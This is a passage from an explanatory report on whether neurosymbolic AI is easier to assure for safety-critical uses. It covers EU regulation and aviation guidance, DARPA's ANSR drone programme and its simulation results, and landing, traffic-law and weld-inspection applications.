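The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest rules. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components used to manage road traffic or electricity supply, and AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under certain other EU laws. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists itself and to 2 August 2028 for the products. The most relevant ones are:

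- *Transparency* (Article 13): the organisations that use the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and foreseeable risks.
- *Human oversight* (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
- *Accuracy and robustness* (Article 15): the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cope with errors and faults. The Act gives no figure.

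Other articles require suitable training data and automatic logs. A symbolic level could supply much of the log, and an operator may find "site B, because it is flat and clear" easier to interpret than a list of numbers. The symbolic level helps much less with Article 15, because a readable rule with a wrong predicate still produces a wrong output. None of these articles requires a particular type of model or reduces a provider's duties if the model is readable. A provider can also try to meet them with an opaque network, thorough instructions and separate tools for interpreting the output.

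Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. But lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. Developers define the operating conditions, show that their data cover those conditions, and verify the trained model under them, a process that EASA calls *learning assurance*. The guidance also includes objectives for explanations. A pilot needs an explanation in time to act on it, while an engineer or accident investigator needs a more detailed one later.

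A readable model could be an advantage here, because a plan and its preconditions could form part of both explanations. However, the guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and systems that combine learning with logic for later. It would therefore be a poor fit for a drone that learns its skills by trial and error.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards, one on faults in electronics and the other on hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that performs poorly in low sun. Manufacturers who follow it can use any type of model, but they derive safety requirements for each AI component, manage the training and test data throughout the component's life, and write an assurance argument.

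None of the three requires a readable model, so a manufacturer benefits from one only indirectly, if the symbolic level makes part of the evidence easier to produce or check. Whether that saves enough work to cover the cost of the extra labels, rules and predicates is a commercial question, and the answer probably differs between a lift and a self-driving car.

### What DARPA set out to do

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has made the largest attempt to find out whether neurosymbolic systems are easier to assure. In *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), it invited proposals for a programme whose test case was a drone that would explore a crowded city on its own and build a picture of who and what was there. A person would choose only the area. The drone would also carry an "effects" payload, a military term that includes weapons, and a person would supervise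 its use.

DARPA argued that shields and fallback controllers can keep a machine safe, but if its networks do badly in new surroundings, the fallback takes over so often that the machine cannot finish its job. Retraining doesn't guarantee that the fault goes away. DARPA expected networks combined with background knowledge to generalise better and to supply evidence for an assurance argument. It based this confidence partly on the study by Anderson and colleagues that introduced REVEL, the system with a verified symbolic controller behind a neural policy.

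The programme defines a system as trustworthy if it meets these conditions:

- It is robust to disturbances, including those that an adversary designs.
- An assurance framework supports it, combining different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to a specification and "models of fitness".

This definition doesn't mention readability. A system could meet the last condition through a mathematical proof that very few people understand. The plan for measuring trustworthiness includes "transparency", but bases it on the assurance argument and its evidence, not on whether operators can predict what the drone will do. Soldiers were to give feedback only in the final phase.

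DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names eight organisations that would develop algorithms: the University of California's Los Angeles and Berkeley campuses, the University of Central Florida, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, Monash, SRI International and Collins Aerospace. Berkeley, Vanderbilt, SRI and Collins would also work on assurance. Systems & Technology Research would build the test environment, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate the results. The laboratory would also act as a *red team*, which tries to break the systems and refute the claims in their assurance cases. This is valuable because most of the results described so far come from the people who built the system.

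According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, which quotes DARPA's budget book, the programme's budget was $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, or about $47 million in total. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts SRI's share at $5.4 million, for a framework called TrinityNS that combines foundation models with logic programming.

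DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement over existing baselines and a performance loss of less than 5% when the red team changed the scenario, for example by altering how people and vehicles moved. The second goal measures robustness rather than reliability, so a drone could meet it by finding only 60% of its targets in normal conditions and 58% in altered ones.

### What the programme has published

Development began in simulation. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment, HAMERITT. For the programme's first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighbourhood, varying the snow, rain, fog, wind, camera noise and the drone's flight path.

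Each mission combines camera images with symbolic information, such as areas to search, zones to avoid and facts about the target's surroundings, for example that a white garage is to the right of the target car. Reviewers have to read the definitions of these spatial relations carefully. Angles run counterclockwise from the direction the car faces, so the garage is `RIGHT_OF` the car at about 270 degrees and `LEFT_OF` it at about 90. But `IN_FRONT_OF` means about 180 degrees, which puts the garage behind the car. That definition makes sense only if read in reverse, with the car in front of the garage.

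The early tests also separated perception from movement. Systems that only had to steer the drone received the target's true position as soon as it came into a camera's view, so a misread predicate could not affect them. This separation makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but these tests cannot show how the parts work together. Keno and colleagues list integrated missions and live flights as future work.

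Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *NEUSIS*, report a test of a complete system in this environment. The drone had five minutes to find particular cars, such as "a red SUV", in an area of 500 by 500 metres. The system has three main parts:

1. The perception component, GRiD, detects cars, classifies their type and colour, and estimates their position.
2. A symbolic world model combines detections over time and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall.
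3. The planner, SNaC, decides which areas to search and for how long, then finds routes around obstacles and keep-out zones.

The baseline used YOLO-World, a neural object detector, and Fields2Cover, a conventional planner for covering an area systematically. A target counted as found if the system reported it within 5 metres of its true position.

| Perception | Planner | Symbolic world model | Targets found |
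|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | Fields2Cover | No | 29.6% |
| YOLO-World | SNaC | No | 31.7% |
| GRiD | Fields2Cover | No | 36.2% |
| GRiD | Fields2Cover | Yes | 36.3% |
| GRiD | SNaC | No | 40.3% |
| GRiD | SNaC | Yes | 61.8% |

The complete system found about twice as many targets as the baseline. Adding the symbolic world model improved the result by more than 21 percentage points with SNaC but by almost nothing with Fields2Cover, presumably because only SNaC uses the model's beliefs to decide where to search next. This is good evidence that a symbolic model can improve performance when the rest of the system uses it.

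The test is much weaker evidence of safety. The world model started with a correct map of all walls, trees and other fixed objects, so the test doesn't show what happens when the map is out of date. The main comparison covers success, search times and the accuracy of the reports, but not how often the drone entered a keep-out zone. About 40% of the targets in the final reports were wrong, and a payload supervisor who read "red SUV, inside the search area" could not tell from those words whether that target was one of them.

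The programme was originally scheduled to end around January 2027 with live exercises. As of October 2026, neither the red team's findings nor any live exercise results appear to be public. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a project page from one of the teams, acknowledges that the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

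DARPA has continued to fund the idea. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports the February launch of CLARA, a program that aims to integrate machine learning and automated reasoning more tightly than attaching a reasoning component to a language model does. The awards are small, capped at $2 million each for two years, including any contribution from the recipient (DARPA, 2026).

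CLARA's definition of assurance goes further than the earlier programme's by including "strong explainability to humans". One applicant asked whether logical proofs and vetted building blocks would be enough to show this, or whether teams should plan studies with human participants. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that only the independent evaluators are expected to need ethics approval for such studies. The evaluators may still test the explanations on people, but developers can complete the programme without doing so, even though Siu and colleagues found that readers often misjudge formal specifications.

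### Other applications and how far they have got

Landing is a more limited task than searching a city, which makes it a better candidate for a safety case. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns a drone's camera images into a graph of the objects and surfaces below, with a probability attached to each judgement. Symbolic rules then check whether a site is flat enough, far enough from obstacles and consistent with its surroundings. Perception and building the graph take up most of the computing time. The readable rules take only a small fraction, so their computing time is not an obstacle to running such a system on a small drone.

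In 72 simulated scenarios, the system made 61 successful assessments, while four competing systems made between 37 and 57. It clearly outperformed the weakest competitor, but its lead of four scenarios over the strongest could be due to chance. Even if it succeeded in every scenario where that competitor did, plus four more, two equally good systems would show such a one-sided difference about one time in eight. For a safety case, the 11 failures matter more than the ranking. An assessor would need to know how many were safe sites that the drone rejected and how many were dangerous sites that it accepted.

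Companies have begun to advertise the approach for driving. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports a 2026 announcement by Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies and Ignite, a venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella. Their simulation-based software translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and compares a vehicle's decisions with them. The companies claim it will let manufacturers generate "deterministic evidence" of safe and lawful behaviour for European type approval, the procedure that admits a vehicle model to the market. The announcement gives no test results.

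"Deterministic" means that the same facts always lead to the same verdict, so an assessor can repeat the check and trace it to a particular law. A repeatable verdict doesn't show that the facts were right. The companies mention vehicles that drove into flooded roads as an example of the industry's difficulties. A rule against driving into deep water is easy to write, but the vehicle also has to recognise that the shiny surface ahead is water and estimate its depth. If the concept extractor reports wet asphalt, the software could produce a complete record of lawful driving even as the car drives into deep water.

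Translating the laws also requires judgement. A law may require drivers to keep a "safe distance", which a program can check only after someone chooses a number. If the engineers choose two seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs a gap of 60 metres. The record then proves that the car kept 60 metres away, but not that this distance was safe on ice. But the number is visible in the rules, so a regulator can object to it before the car is on the road.

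Manufacturing is an easier place to start because people can stay in charge of every decision. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a project with two case studies, one on weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and the other on assembly lines at General Motors. In the welding study, neural networks detect defects in pictures of welds. A *knowledge graph*, which stores engineering facts as links between items, then provides a possible cause. For example, if the network detects small gas holes, the graph may link them to an electrode that moved too fast. A person reviews the suggested cause before anyone changes a setting.

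The researchers are still building and testing this system and have not yet shown that its explanations are right. A link in the graph gives a possible cause of gas holes, but the voltage may have caused them in this weld instead. A welder can test an explanation by changing one setting and looking at the next weld, so the project could record how often the explanations are right in a real workplace, which the drone simulations can't do.

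| Application | Stage | Published evidence | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone search | Simulation | 61.8% of targets found | The system, during the search |
| Choice of landing site | Simulation | 61 of 72 assessments successful | Not tested in a real landing |
| Compliance with traffic law | Company announcement | None | The vehicle's own control system |
| Weld inspection | In development with a manufacturer | None yet | A person |

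None of these systems has reached certified use, and as of October 2026 there is no well-known example of a certified machine that runs a learned neurosymbolic controller. Certified software has long contained hand-written rules, but that experience applies only to the symbolic half of these systems, because nobody had to show that a network had learned what the names in the rules meant. The physical tests described earlier took place in laboratories. In one of them, *NS-VLA* failed 40% of the time, so it would need a separate safeguard before it could work next to people.
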